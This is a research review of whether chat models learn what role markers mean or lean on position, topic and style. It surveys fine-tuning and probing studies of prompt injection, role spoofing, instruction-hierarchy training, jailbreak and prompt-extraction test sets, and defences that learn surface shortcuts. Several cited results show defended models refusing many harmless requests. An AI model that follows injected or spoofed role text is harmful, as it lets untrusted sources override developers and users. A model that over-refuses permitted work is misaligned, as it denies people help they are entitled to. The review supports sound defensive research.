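# Whether language models learn the meaning of chat roles or only their formatting

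## What chat roles are and how a model could learn them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into a chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, through post-training, which teaches it to answer people rather than continue their text. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The usual roles are system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for results from a web search or a program. Some models have another role for their own reasoning.

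The network has no separate input for roles. It receives one stream of tokens, in which a few role markers show where each message begins and ends and which role it has. Chat models clearly learn to use these markers, but it is much less clear whether they learn from them who is speaking and with what authority, or learn a layout and rely on other cues that usually come with it, such as a message's position, topic and style. This matters in practice because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from a low-authority source, such as a command hidden in a web page, as if it came from a source with higher authority.

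### From a list of messages to one sequence

A program called the chat template flattens the list of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes one derived from ChatML, OpenAI's early attempt at a standard format. For each message, the template writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the text of the message and a closing marker. At the end it can add another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker.

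Suppose that a developer has written "Answer in French." and a user asks "Where is the station?" Leaving out the line breaks between messages, the network receives or produces these pieces in this order:

| Piece of the sequence | Kind of token | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| opening marker | special | template |
| the word "system", line break | ordinary text | template |
| "Answer in French." | ordinary text | developer |
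| closing marker | special | template |
| opening marker | special | template |
| the word "user", line break | ordinary text | template |
| "Where is the station?" | ordinary text | user |
| closing marker | special | template |
| opening marker | special | template |
| the word "assistant", line break | ordinary text | template |
| the answer, in French | ordinary text | model |
| closing marker | special | model |

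In ChatML, the opening marker is the same for every role, and the role's name is in the same string of ordinary text as the message, according to a copy of OpenAI's description of the format in edwardzjl (2023), *openai's chat markup language*. An everyday English word in a particular position therefore distinguishes a system message from a user message. Meta's Llama 3 works in a similar way, with special tokens on either side of the role's name. Other templates, such as those of the open models Zephyr and Tülu, write the name inside the marker.

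The tokens in a message's text don't indicate its role. "Station" enters the network as the same token whether a user, a developer or a web page supplied it. The network has to carry information about the word's role forward from the header, possibly across thousands of tokens, or infer it from the surrounding text.

OpenAI's (2024) guidance on model behaviour notes that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. A role is therefore the application's record of where a piece of text came from, rather than a guess.

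### Why special tokens replaced plain labels

Earlier formats used ordinary words as labels. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), one of the first came from Anthropic, which put "human:" before the user's text and "assistant:" before the reply. A pretrained model adapts to this easily, presumably because it has already read many transcripts and interviews. But because the labels are common words, a model may have trouble telling them from the same words used in other ways, such as in a play or an interview that a user pastes in. The team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, instead used ChatML, whose special tokens do not occur in the pretraining text.

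Security was another motive. If an application builds the whole sequence as one raw string, a user can forge a message by typing the characters of a marker. OpenAI compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Software prevents this kind of forgery if it inserts the special tokens separately and encodes everything the user types as ordinary text. OpenAI also hoped that marking the source of every passage would let the model tell a developer's instructions from a user's, and let developers "mitigate and eventually solve injections".

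A token that never occurs in pretraining starts without a meaning, so post-training has to supply one. Microsoft writes in its developer documentation that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. To show the change during training, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a pretrained one-billion-parameter model on a small set of conversations and printing its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops where it should.

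Models that go through the full process follow the format, in Lambert's words, "with perfect consistency". A model can do this, starting and ending its reply in the right places and never writing the user's next message, without any internal record that text in the system slot outranks text in the user's slot. OpenAI's description gives an example in which the system markers were in place but carried little of their intended authority. The company had so far trained on only a few system messages, so its models gave much more weight to examples in user messages, and developers whose system instructions failed could try moving them there.

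### What training attaches to each role

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the text a model sees under each role during post-training. System text is authoritative. The training examples show the model following it, and it contains no harmful requests. Assistant text is usually "on-policy", meaning it comes from the model or resembles what the model ought to produce, and training optimises this text. User and tool text is usually "off-policy", meaning it comes from another process, and it may contain typos, rudeness or harmful requests.

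In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that a role should convey to the model who is speaking, how to interpret the content and what to generate next. User text is external, possibly adversarial, and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Reasoning text is the model's thinking, whose conclusions it should act on. Tool text is also external, and the model should use it but never follow instructions in it.

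The word "authority" tends to conflate at least two properties, the right to give instructions and credibility. A model that had learned the roles properly would distinguish between them. For example, a search result with last night's basketball score has no right to instruct anyone, but the model should believe it. A user may instruct the model and still be wrong about the score.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) made the right to instruct an explicit training aim. It ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. Under this scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, as when the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, meaning one that opposes the higher-ranked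 instructions or is unrelated to them, and refuse if it cannot ignore it.

To build training data for aligned instructions, they split a composite request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed these at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking text. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63 per cent, and robustness to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, by over 30 per cent. The model also refused some harmless requests. Later work has kept the aim and refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and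 reports that no published recipe goes beyond three or four.

In their 2024 recipe, Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that any instruction in a web page or other tool output is misaligned. This is a sensible policy, but it means a model could get this part of the data right by learning either "ignore commands in tool messages" or "ignore sentences that look like injected commands".

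### Why the data cannot settle what the model learns

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, makes this ambiguity worse. In pretraining every token counts. In supervised fine-tuning on conversations, developers usually mask the prompt, so that the model is not trying to predict what users will write:

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's reply and 0 for all others. Bai and colleagues mask system and user text this way for Qwen. Lambert explains that in longer conversations, some developers set mₜ to 1 only for the final reply, while others do so for every assistant message.

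This loss therefore rewards a model for identifying a passage as user text only when doing so helps it predict a later assistant token. If another cue supplies the same information, the markers don't improve the prediction.

And other cues do supply it. A system message, where there is one, stands first. Lambert's template even raises an error unless user and assistant messages alternate after it, so a model that merely counted messages could name the role of each one. Topic is nearly as reliable, because system messages define tasks and user messages supply the questions or material. As for style, Ye and colleagues call role markers and style "perfectly correlated" in labelled conversations: user text looks like questions, reasoning text sounds like analysis. (One can find exceptions in real logs, where users paste in essays and system prompts, but they are not what dominates ordinary chat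 data.)

If another cue identifies the role in every training conversation, a network that relies on that cue and one that relies on the role markers can make identical predictions on the whole training set, and so have the same loss. Which network training produces then depends on what is easier to learn. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish invariant signals, which are the relative order of the messages and the markers between them, from spurious ones, such as the type of task and nearness to the start of the text. They suspect that the markers are at a disadvantage because pretrained networks are already very good at singling out the first few tokens of a sequence but have seen far less text with role markers. This explanation of the mechanism is reasonable but conjectural.

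### Three things a model might have learned

A model might use shortcuts, which are cues that predict the role in training but don't define it. For example, it might treat any text near the start as binding, or any text that looks like a familiar task as an instruction. Such a model would not need to represent a speaker, because it could go directly from the cue to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues report fine-tuned models that rely on both cues.

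Alternatively, the model might represent who is speaking and infer this from the style of the text. Style is still a shortcut in this case, but the model uses it to form an internal estimate of the speaker, which can be wrong. Ye and colleagues defend this view, which they call role confusion.

Or the model might represent the role that the markers state. In an ordinary conversation all three accounts predict the same behaviour. They come apart only when somebody arranges a conflict between the markers and the other cues:

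| Conflict | Shortcut (position or topic) | Inference from sound | Role as marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text in the same place gets a different role marker | Little changes | Little changes | Internal role and treatment both change |
| Filler pushes the key system instruction away from the start | The instruction loses force, if position is the cue | Little changes | Little changes |
| A tool result reads like a user's request | The outcome follows position and topic | The model treats it as user text | The model treats it as tool output |
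| Someone removes the markers and leaves the text alone | Little changes | The internal role persists | The internal role fades |

A real network could well be a mixture of these pure types. Markers and style might both feed one internal estimate, in which case it matters which has more influence. Or the network might represent the marked role and the apparent speaker separately, and use one for some decisions and the other for the rest. An experiment that rules out a pure type does not rule out these mixtures.

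### What would count as learning the meaning

Saying that a model has learned what a role means requires a stricter standard than a difference in its internal states. "System" and "user" are different tokens, so the states after them will differ in some way whatever the model has learned.

A model's representation of a role should follow the role marker even when position, topic and style suggest a different role. If those cues agree with the marker, a correct result doesn't show that the model used the marker. The representation should also hold for a recipe as well as a legal question, in long and short conversations, and across different ways of writing the markers. Special tokens are a convention, so a model shouldn't be expected to understand a template it has never seen in training. But if a model trained on several templates has a separate, unrelated signal for each, it has learned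 several layouts rather than what the roles mean.

Finally, the model should use the representation in more than one kind of decision. Researchers most often test which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. The model also has to decide whether to accept a statement as a conclusion it has already reached, whether a passage calls for an answer, and whose opinion "I think" expresses. A signal that affects all of these decisions in the appropriate directions is hard to describe as anything but a representation of who is speaking, whereas one that affects only refusals might detect suspicious text and merely correlate with roles.

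All three demands admit of degrees, and a model may meet one and fail another.

### Misperceiving a role and ignoring it

If an experimenter moves an instruction from the user message to the system message and the model's output stays the same, the model may still be able to tell the roles apart. Ye and colleagues point out that unchanged output has two possible causes. The model may have misperceived the role, meaning that its internal states don't carry the correct role, or it may have perceived the role correctly and failed to apply the hierarchy. Only the first would be a failure to learn what the markers mean. The remedy for the second would presumably be training on conflicting instructions rather than clearer markers.

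Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. If a model ignores a request for secret files that appears in a web page, it may have registered that the request came from a tool, or it may have learned in training to refuse such requests wherever they occur. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for models trained to resist attacks. Since the hostile instructions appear only in user messages, in both training and testing, we can't tell from a high score whether the model distinguishes roles or recognises attack patterns.

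Careful test design can remove some of the ambiguity about why a model follows the wrong instruction. In the hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues, a user's instruction is often legitimate, so a model that follows the wrong one may have confused the roles or may only have failed to detect the conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their tests to tasks in which everything in the user message is data and the model should not follow any instruction in it. This addresses the undetected conflict, but a model could still fail by disregarding a role it has learned, and detecting that requires examining more than its output.

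### Internal states, probes, patching and steering

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a vector of a thousand to several thousand numbers for each token. This vector, written hₜ for the token at position t, is the token's internal state after that layer. At first it encodes little more than the token's identity. The layers then add information from earlier tokens, which is how the role given in a header can reach a word in the middle of a message. But a state also encodes many other things, including grammar, subject, position and what is likely to come next, and no entry in the vector is labeled as the role. A difference between two states therefore doesn't show which of these things differs.

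A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from these states. For roles it computes p(role | hₜ) = softmax(W hₜ + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the researcher fits W and b on examples whose role is known. If the examples are ordinary conversations, the probe can succeed by picking up style. Ye and colleagues avoid this by wrapping each passage of web text in each of five roles, with 1,250 sequences per model, so that the wording cannot help the probe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses the same method on a smaller scale, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation, on a Qwen and a Gemma model. Even with this control, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can extract, and the network may not use it. A failed probe may mean that the information is absent or that it has a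 form the classifier cannot read. A probe fitted on web documents can also be wrong about dialogue, because dialogue looks quite different.

Patching tests whether a model's internal state affects its behaviour, which reading the state alone cannot show. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the same message marked once as user text and once as tool text, and copies an internal state, or one component of it, from one run into the other. To replace only the component along a unit vector v, the researcher changes the state h to h + (v · (h′ − h)) v, where h′ is the corresponding state from the other run. If the model now treats the tool message as it would a user message, the copied part contains information that affects the behaviour. That information may include more than the role, because the patch also copies any other difference between the runs along v. Patching can also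 create states that the network would never produce by itself. If the behaviour does not change, that is only weak evidence that the copied information is irrelevant, because the same information may still affect the output through layers or positions that were not patched.

Steering needs no second run. The researcher adds a chosen direction v to the model's internal states as it runs, changing h to h + αv, and varies the strength α. The direction often comes from a probe, or from the average difference between states under two roles. A graded and specific change in behaviour is decent evidence that the direction can influence how the model treats a message. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in normal operation, because a large enough change along many directions will alter a network's behaviour, and at high strengths the output may degrade. Useful controls are random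 directions of the same length and tasks on which the role should make no difference. A problem that is harder to fix also affects the probe that supplied the direction. If the direction mixes "marked as user" with "sounds like a user", steering changes both, and the researcher cannot tell from the resulting behaviour which one caused it.

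## Fine-tuning experiments that separate role learning from shortcuts

Fine-tuning lets researchers choose which cues accompany a role marker in training, then separate the cues from the marker in a test. For example, if the system messages in a training set always contain a certain kind of task, researchers can put that kind of task in a user message and see whether the model follows it. Wang and colleagues used tests like this for most of their study. They began with a pilot on a model that had been through hierarchy training, to find out whether such training makes a model more sensitive to roles.

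### The same sentence on either side of a boundary

For the pilot, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues. The test prompts covered ten domains, including finance, law and healthcare. In each prompt, the system message described a service and gave the exact wording for refusing certain requests. For example, a bot that offered general financial tips had to refuse to recommend specific investments, and the user then asked it for such a recommendation.

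Every prompt had two versions, both with a sentence that cancelled the developer's restriction. This sentence came at the end of the system message in one version and at the start of the user message in the other, so its position in the sequence was almost the same. Only the developer can lift the restriction, so a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the cancelling sentence is in the system message.

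| Model | Refusals, sentence in user message | Refusals, sentence in system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The refusal rate differed between the two roles by 26 percentage points before fine-tuning and by almost nothing afterwards. With 50 prompts and ten replies to each, the fine-tuned model did not refuse in one reply with one role and four with the other.

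The fine-tuned model's behaviour looks like pattern matching. In hierarchy training, sentences that cancel a restriction come from users, so a model can learn to disregard them wherever they occur. The usual security tests also put these sentences in user messages, so they would not reveal this shortcut. The fine-tuned model scored 99.8 per cent with that arrangement.

The pilot is only suggestive. A system message that states a restriction and then cancels it contradicts itself, so a refusal isn't clearly wrong, and even the original model refused about three-quarters of the time. The fine-tuned model may also have recognised the role and refused anyway. Still, the pilot shows that training a model to follow the hierarchy can make its behaviour less sensitive to roles while its security score stays near the maximum.

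### Harmless training data and hostile tests

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data so that the model had no attack patterns to memorise. Their initial dataset has about 2,300 examples built on 50 system tasks, such as summarising, translating and checking grammar. GPT-4 wrote the user messages to be ambiguous, so that each could be read either as text for the system task or as a separate request.

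In one example, the system message asks the model to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user message is "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply is "Hypothetical". A model that took the user's text as an instruction would speculate about immortality instead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the target replies after being explicitly told to treat the user's text as data.

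They then fine-tuned the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model and repeated the main experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Gemma came without a system role, so they added one to its template, and the model learned about that role only from this fine-tuning. For both models they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They applied it only to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others.

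The hostile test messages came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to get a secret out of a model or talk it past a password check. In the tests, the system message defines such a check, and the model succeeds if it carries it out no matter what the user's text asks for. The Gandalf Summarization set had 114 messages, and each of the other sets had 500.

| Test set (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Before fine-tuning | Initial data | With swapped roles added |
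|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on the initial data, which contained no attacks, raised the Gandalf scores from near zero to about 90 per cent, but the Tensor Trust scores were much lower. Someone who had run only the two Gandalf tests would probably have concluded that the model had learned to separate the roles. Gemma's results were similarly uneven, at 99 and 100 per cent on the Gandalf sets but 70 and 37 per cent on Tensor Trust.

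### When the task gives the role away

Wang and colleagues examined some of the easier attacks that still worked. In one, the system message told the model to look for an exact phrase in the user's text and give one of two fixed replies, but the user message asked for a grammar check, and the model checked the grammar. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the system messages used for training, so the researchers suspected that the model was recognising instructions by the type of task.

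To test this, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. In the example above, "What if humans could live forever?" becomes the system message and the request to classify a question becomes the user message. Under the rules of the experiment, the question is now the instruction and the classification request is only data. A model that had learned the roles would respond to the question, whereas one that had learned which tasks count as instructions would still reply "Hypothetical".

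The outputs stayed largely the same after the swap, though the study doesn't report how often. The swap had put the question first in the sequence and given it the system marker, so the type of task affected this model's outputs more than position and marker combined.

The remedy was to add exchanged examples to the training data, with target replies that ignore whatever is now in the user message. Once the same content occurs in both roles, it no longer predicts the role. The last column of the table shows the results, with the biggest gain on Tensor Trust extraction, from 33 to 96 per cent. Longer training can't explain this, because the Llama run on the enlarged data stopped after about 1,000 examples (500 steps of two), while the run on the initial data went through all 2,300.

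Even in the enlarged data, the system message always comes first, so a model could score just as well by treating early text as instructions and later text as data, without using the role markers.

### Closeness to the start of the text

Until then, every system message had contained only the key instruction, but real system messages often open with background or general advice. Wang and colleagues therefore added "You are an AI assistant" and a varying number of maxims, such as "Safeguard truth and accuracy", as filler. They put the filler either before or after the key instruction and tested the model trained on swapped roles.

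Adding filler before the key instruction in the system message made the model far more likely to follow the user's text. Adding the same filler after the instruction had a much smaller effect, so the length of the system message can't be the cause. Distance between the key instruction and the user's text can't be the cause either, because only filler after the instruction increases that distance.

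To look more closely, the researchers used a simplified task. The system message asks whether the user's text contains a certain password, and the model should answer "Yes" or "No". The user's text is designed to make the reply begin with some other word, such as "apple". They compared the logits, the scores the network gives to possible next tokens, for all three words.

Without filler, "apple" scored far below both permitted answers, and accuracy was 100 per cent. The first filler sentences raised its score steeply and lowered the other two, so accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Accuracy then declined slowly as more sentences were added. Wang and colleagues' interpretation is that the model treats the text nearest the start as its binding instruction and gives all later text equal priority. Because the filler sets no task, the key instruction and the user's request have the same priority,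 and the model often follows the user's request.

Filler sentences also have a meaning, which might distract the model for some other reason. Two further tests removed it. In one, the researchers inserted tokens with nothing in them but line breaks and blanks. In the other they inserted nothing and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that tell the network where each token stands, so that the key instruction seemed to come later than it did. In both tests the model gradually stopped treating the system text as an instruction as the distance grew. The change of position IDs is the best evidence in the study for a position shortcut, because every word and every marker stayed as it was. (Probes point the same way: Ye and colleagues find that position outweighs the markers in whether a model represents text as system text.)

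Distance may not be the only factor, though. Blank tokens and altered position IDs weakened the instruction gradually, whereas most of the damage from filler sentences came at once. A sentence like "Safeguard truth and accuracy" is itself an instruction, so it could take the key instruction's place as well as push it back a few tokens. The fine-tuned model may have learned partly to obey what is near the start and partly to obey the first instruction.

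### Are the markers too weak a signal?

Wang and colleagues suspect that role markers are a weak signal. In one comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on the initial data but also trained the embeddings of the marker tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens at the input, which should have made the markers easier to use. On Llama, the four scores changed from 90, 86, 33 and 33 per cent to 93, 89, 35 and 32. On Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction rose from 70 to 75 per cent and hijacking stayed at 37.

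They take this to mean that markers remain too weak even after the change. Another explanation is that the type of task already identifies the role in the initial data, so training does little to make the model use the markers, however distinct they are. However, a gap in the position numbers between system and user text did help on the same data, so the strength of a role cue evidently matters too.

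*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy experiment that makes the effect of the training data easier to see. It trains two-layer transformers on artificial conversations in which the tokens in user and tool messages come from different distributions. The correct reply depends on whether the preceding message came from the user or a tool. Two layers are enough to apply the correct rule, which is to find the latest genuine start marker and read the role that follows it.

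The experiments imitated the usual stages of training. Pretraining used mostly unmarked text, with role labels written as ordinary text in a tenth of the documents, and instruction tuning then introduced special role markers. After this, the models were almost perfect on normal conversations, but they relied on the words in a message to identify its role. When a tool message contained user-like tokens, they replied as if to a user. The next stage trained them on such mismatched messages with the correct replies. They then relied on role labels instead of the words, but they didn't distinguish the special markers from imitations in ordinary text.

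Neither stage after pretraining included any imitations, so trusting imitations and ignoring them would fit that data equally well. The models did learn to use structure, so weak markers can't fully explain their errors. A stronger marker might affect which shortcut a model adopts, but the data would still be ambiguous.

### Removing one cue at a time

Wang and colleagues also weakened the position shortcut by adding training examples with general instructions inserted at random before the key instruction. This made the model less fragile, but they regard the approach as an endless cycle in which each round of new examples removes one shortcut and the model can then learn another.

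Edelman and colleagues tested this on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, by showing it conversations and asking whether a given passage came from a tool. One fine-tuned version learned to resist misleading content, meaning text that reads as if it came from another role. Another learned to resist imitation markers. Neither version had seen the test examples.

| Accuracy in naming the source | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
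|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training carried over perfectly to new examples of the same cue and hardly at all to the other cue. This supports the complaint about patching, but neither version was trained on both cues, so the table doesn't show that a broad enough mixture would fail.

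The idea of swapping roles has done well on newer models. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, took 99 text-processing instructions, which the language model GLM-5.2 had written and GPT-5.6 Sol had checked, and paired them so that each of two messages asks the model to process the other. The system message might ask for the user message inside XML tags, while the user message asks for the system message with upper and lower case exchanged. If s and u are the two messages, and Tₛ and Tᵤ the operations they request, the preferred and rejected replies are

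y⁺ = Tₛ(u) and y⁻ = Tᵤ(s)

The dataset has 9,544 such pairs, and each also appears with the roles reversed, so a model can't infer the role from the type of task. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B to prefer y⁺ to y⁻. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, measuring performance with conflicting instructions as a share of performance without them. This share rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma.

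The gains extended to conflicts between users and tool results, which the training data didn't contain. One would hope for this if the model had learned about authority. But a model that had learned to follow earlier messages over later ones could make many of the same gains, because the system message again came first in every training example and a user's request normally precedes the tool results it leads to. The study has no test with filler or altered positions to rule this out.

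### How far the findings extend

The models in the original study were small even for 2024, and fine-tuning only their query and key matrices may have influenced what they learned. Changing these matrices alters which positions a token attends to, but not how the layer transforms the information from those positions. Such training might favour rules like "attend to the start". Chen and colleagues also adapted the value, output and feed-forward matrices, but they didn't test for the position shortcut, so their results can't settle this.

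The experiments use only a system message and a user message, so order and role coincide completely. In a long conversation, user and assistant messages alternate, so closeness to the start is a poor guide to who wrote what. The experiments also treat all user text as data. An ordinary chat model has to follow most of what users ask, so it can't have learned to treat everything after the system message as data.

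Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a larger model by October 2026, but several 2026 studies test related questions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3 and Mistral models fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign, two published defences against prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6 per cent of questions from the MMLU benchmark when they came first and 90 per cent when they came second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5 and 4 per cent respectively.

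Both questions were in the same prompt, so a difference in role can't justify the difference in treatment. It probably arises because attacks in the defence data tend to come late in the prompt, so late text becomes a sign of an attack. Li and colleagues also report a shortcut based on words common in attacks, but the evidence for it in fine-tuned models is weaker. When harmless prompts contained such words, three of the four defended models refused them 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the undefended versions did, and the fourth refused them slightly less often. The increases of 40 points or more came from separate filter programs.

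OpenAI has tried to design training that doesn't reward shortcuts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on varied tasks, including harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed through blanket refusal. Its score on Tensor Trust conflicts between system and user rose from 86 to 94 per cent. Small models' near-total failure on tests of this kind therefore doesn't show how current systems perform.

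However, Guo and colleagues put the hostile text only in lower-ranking roles so that a program could grade the replies, and this same arrangement made the pilot's high score ambiguous. In their separate tests of conflicts between roles, the score for developer against user rose from 83 to 95 per cent, while the score for system against developer stayed at 86. That would be consistent with a model that had become less likely to follow users' instructions but no better at comparing ranks, though a single unchanged score is weak evidence. Repeating the pilot's test, with the same sentence in the higher-ranking role, would be more informative.

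The broadest evidence on position comes from finished chat models rather than fine-tuning experiments. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, most of them both with and without a reasoning phase. They varied the position of conflicting instructions without changing the text. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. Every model also followed the earlier line more often when both were in the system message. This resembles what happened when Wang and colleagues put filler before the key instruction, although their filler didn't contradict it.

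When the lines were in separate messages, the advantage of coming first shrank or disappeared, and the first line won in 23 to 63 per cent of cases. A policy at the very start, in the system message, lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of those in which the model acted. If models generally favoured the start of the text, the policy would have prevailed in all of them. The shortcut that Wang and colleagues found therefore looks like a product of their training data, in which one instruction came first and everything after it was material to process. Position still has a strong effect across messages in the Qwen 3 models, but the later message usually wins.

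## Experiments that give the same text a different role

Researchers who study a finished chat model can't choose which cues accompanied the role markers in its training, and they usually can't inspect the training data. But they can give the same text a different role. If the model then behaves differently, the wording can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped the system and user contents on a small model they had fine-tuned themselves. Several groups have since run such tests on released chat models without modifying them.

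### One wrong claim under several labels

Language models often fail to correct mistakes in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked whether this comes from the label on the text. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who trained models on conflicting goals.)

In the arithmetic version of the test, a model solves a word problem in steps, inside passages tagged as its thoughts. The researchers insert a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a new thought and let the model continue for two turns. They keep only the problems on which the model doesn't correct the error. Then they ask it to check its reasoning and name any wrong result before giving a final answer.

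In the baseline, the claim appears only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, a byte-identical copy follows the reasoning, either as a user message, as a calculator tool result, or inside a block tagged "memory" in a system message. A further condition puts "Wait," before the claim in the user message. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judges whether the reply explicitly identifies the claim as wrong.

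The study covers 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The tasks are arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle about putting things in order. In ten combinations, at least one external label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the best label in each of those ten raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten survive a correction for the number of comparisons. These rows show how much the pattern varies:

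| Model and task | Own thoughts only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool result | Copy in memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
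| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Llama's results differ across the three external columns, so its response depends on more than whether a claim came from the model or from outside. A calculator result made almost no difference to its arithmetic, while a memory block increased the number of problems in which it named the error from 0 to 26 out of 30.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, already named the error in three-quarters of cases, so it had little room to improve. Its gain of five problems isn't significant. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, named the error in all 57 trials under every label. Reasoning training doesn't always remove the difference between labels, though, since Qwen3-30B still gained 30 points from the memory block.

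The study can't compare some of the labels on one model, Gemma-3, because its template has no system or tool role. The template turns a system message into a user message and drops a tool message, so the user and memory conditions both gave 97 per cent and the tool condition matched the baseline.

### The second copy and the word "memory"

The baseline contains the wrong claim once, and every other condition contains it twice, with the second copy just before the request for an audit. Repetition alone might help the model find the error. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy among the model's own thoughts as well. They also tested a series of wrappers without role labels, to measure the effect of a visible boundary around the claim, and tried several tags in the system message. They ran all these controls only on Qwen2.5-72B, on arithmetic, with the same pool of 30 problems.

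| Second copy of the claim | Explicit correction |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Among the model's own thoughts | 23.3% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the prefix "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In XML tags with no role | 40.0% |
| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In a tool result | 43.3% |
| In a system message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, tag "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system message, tag "context" or "reference" | 53.3% |
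| In a system message, tag "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tag "memory" | 70.0% |

Repetition explains little of the memory block's effect. Putting a second copy of the text among the model's thoughts added two problems out of 30, while putting the same copy in a memory block added 16.

It is less clear that the role helped. Chen and colleagues credit the role tag for the rise from 40 per cent with XML tags to 70 per cent with the memory block, but the memory block changes both the role of the message and the word in the tag. The nonsense tag, which has the same system role, reached only 30 per cent, below all three wrappers without a role. So on this model the system role by itself added nothing to a bare boundary, and replacing the nonsense tag with the word "memory" added 40 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the wording of the tag accounts for "the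 decisive share". The user message, which contained only the claim, scored one problem higher than the XML tags. So did the tool result, although it also named a calculator as its source.

A model that responds to "memory" in this way has probably picked up something about where the claim came from, but from an English word, which pretraining can teach, rather than from the role marker. The Llama results are better evidence that the markers themselves have an effect. A plain user message containing only the claim raised Llama's score from 0 to 60 per cent on arithmetic and to 93 per cent on the generated logic puzzles. Without the wrapper series for Llama, we can't tell how much of that gain would have come from just putting the claim in brackets.

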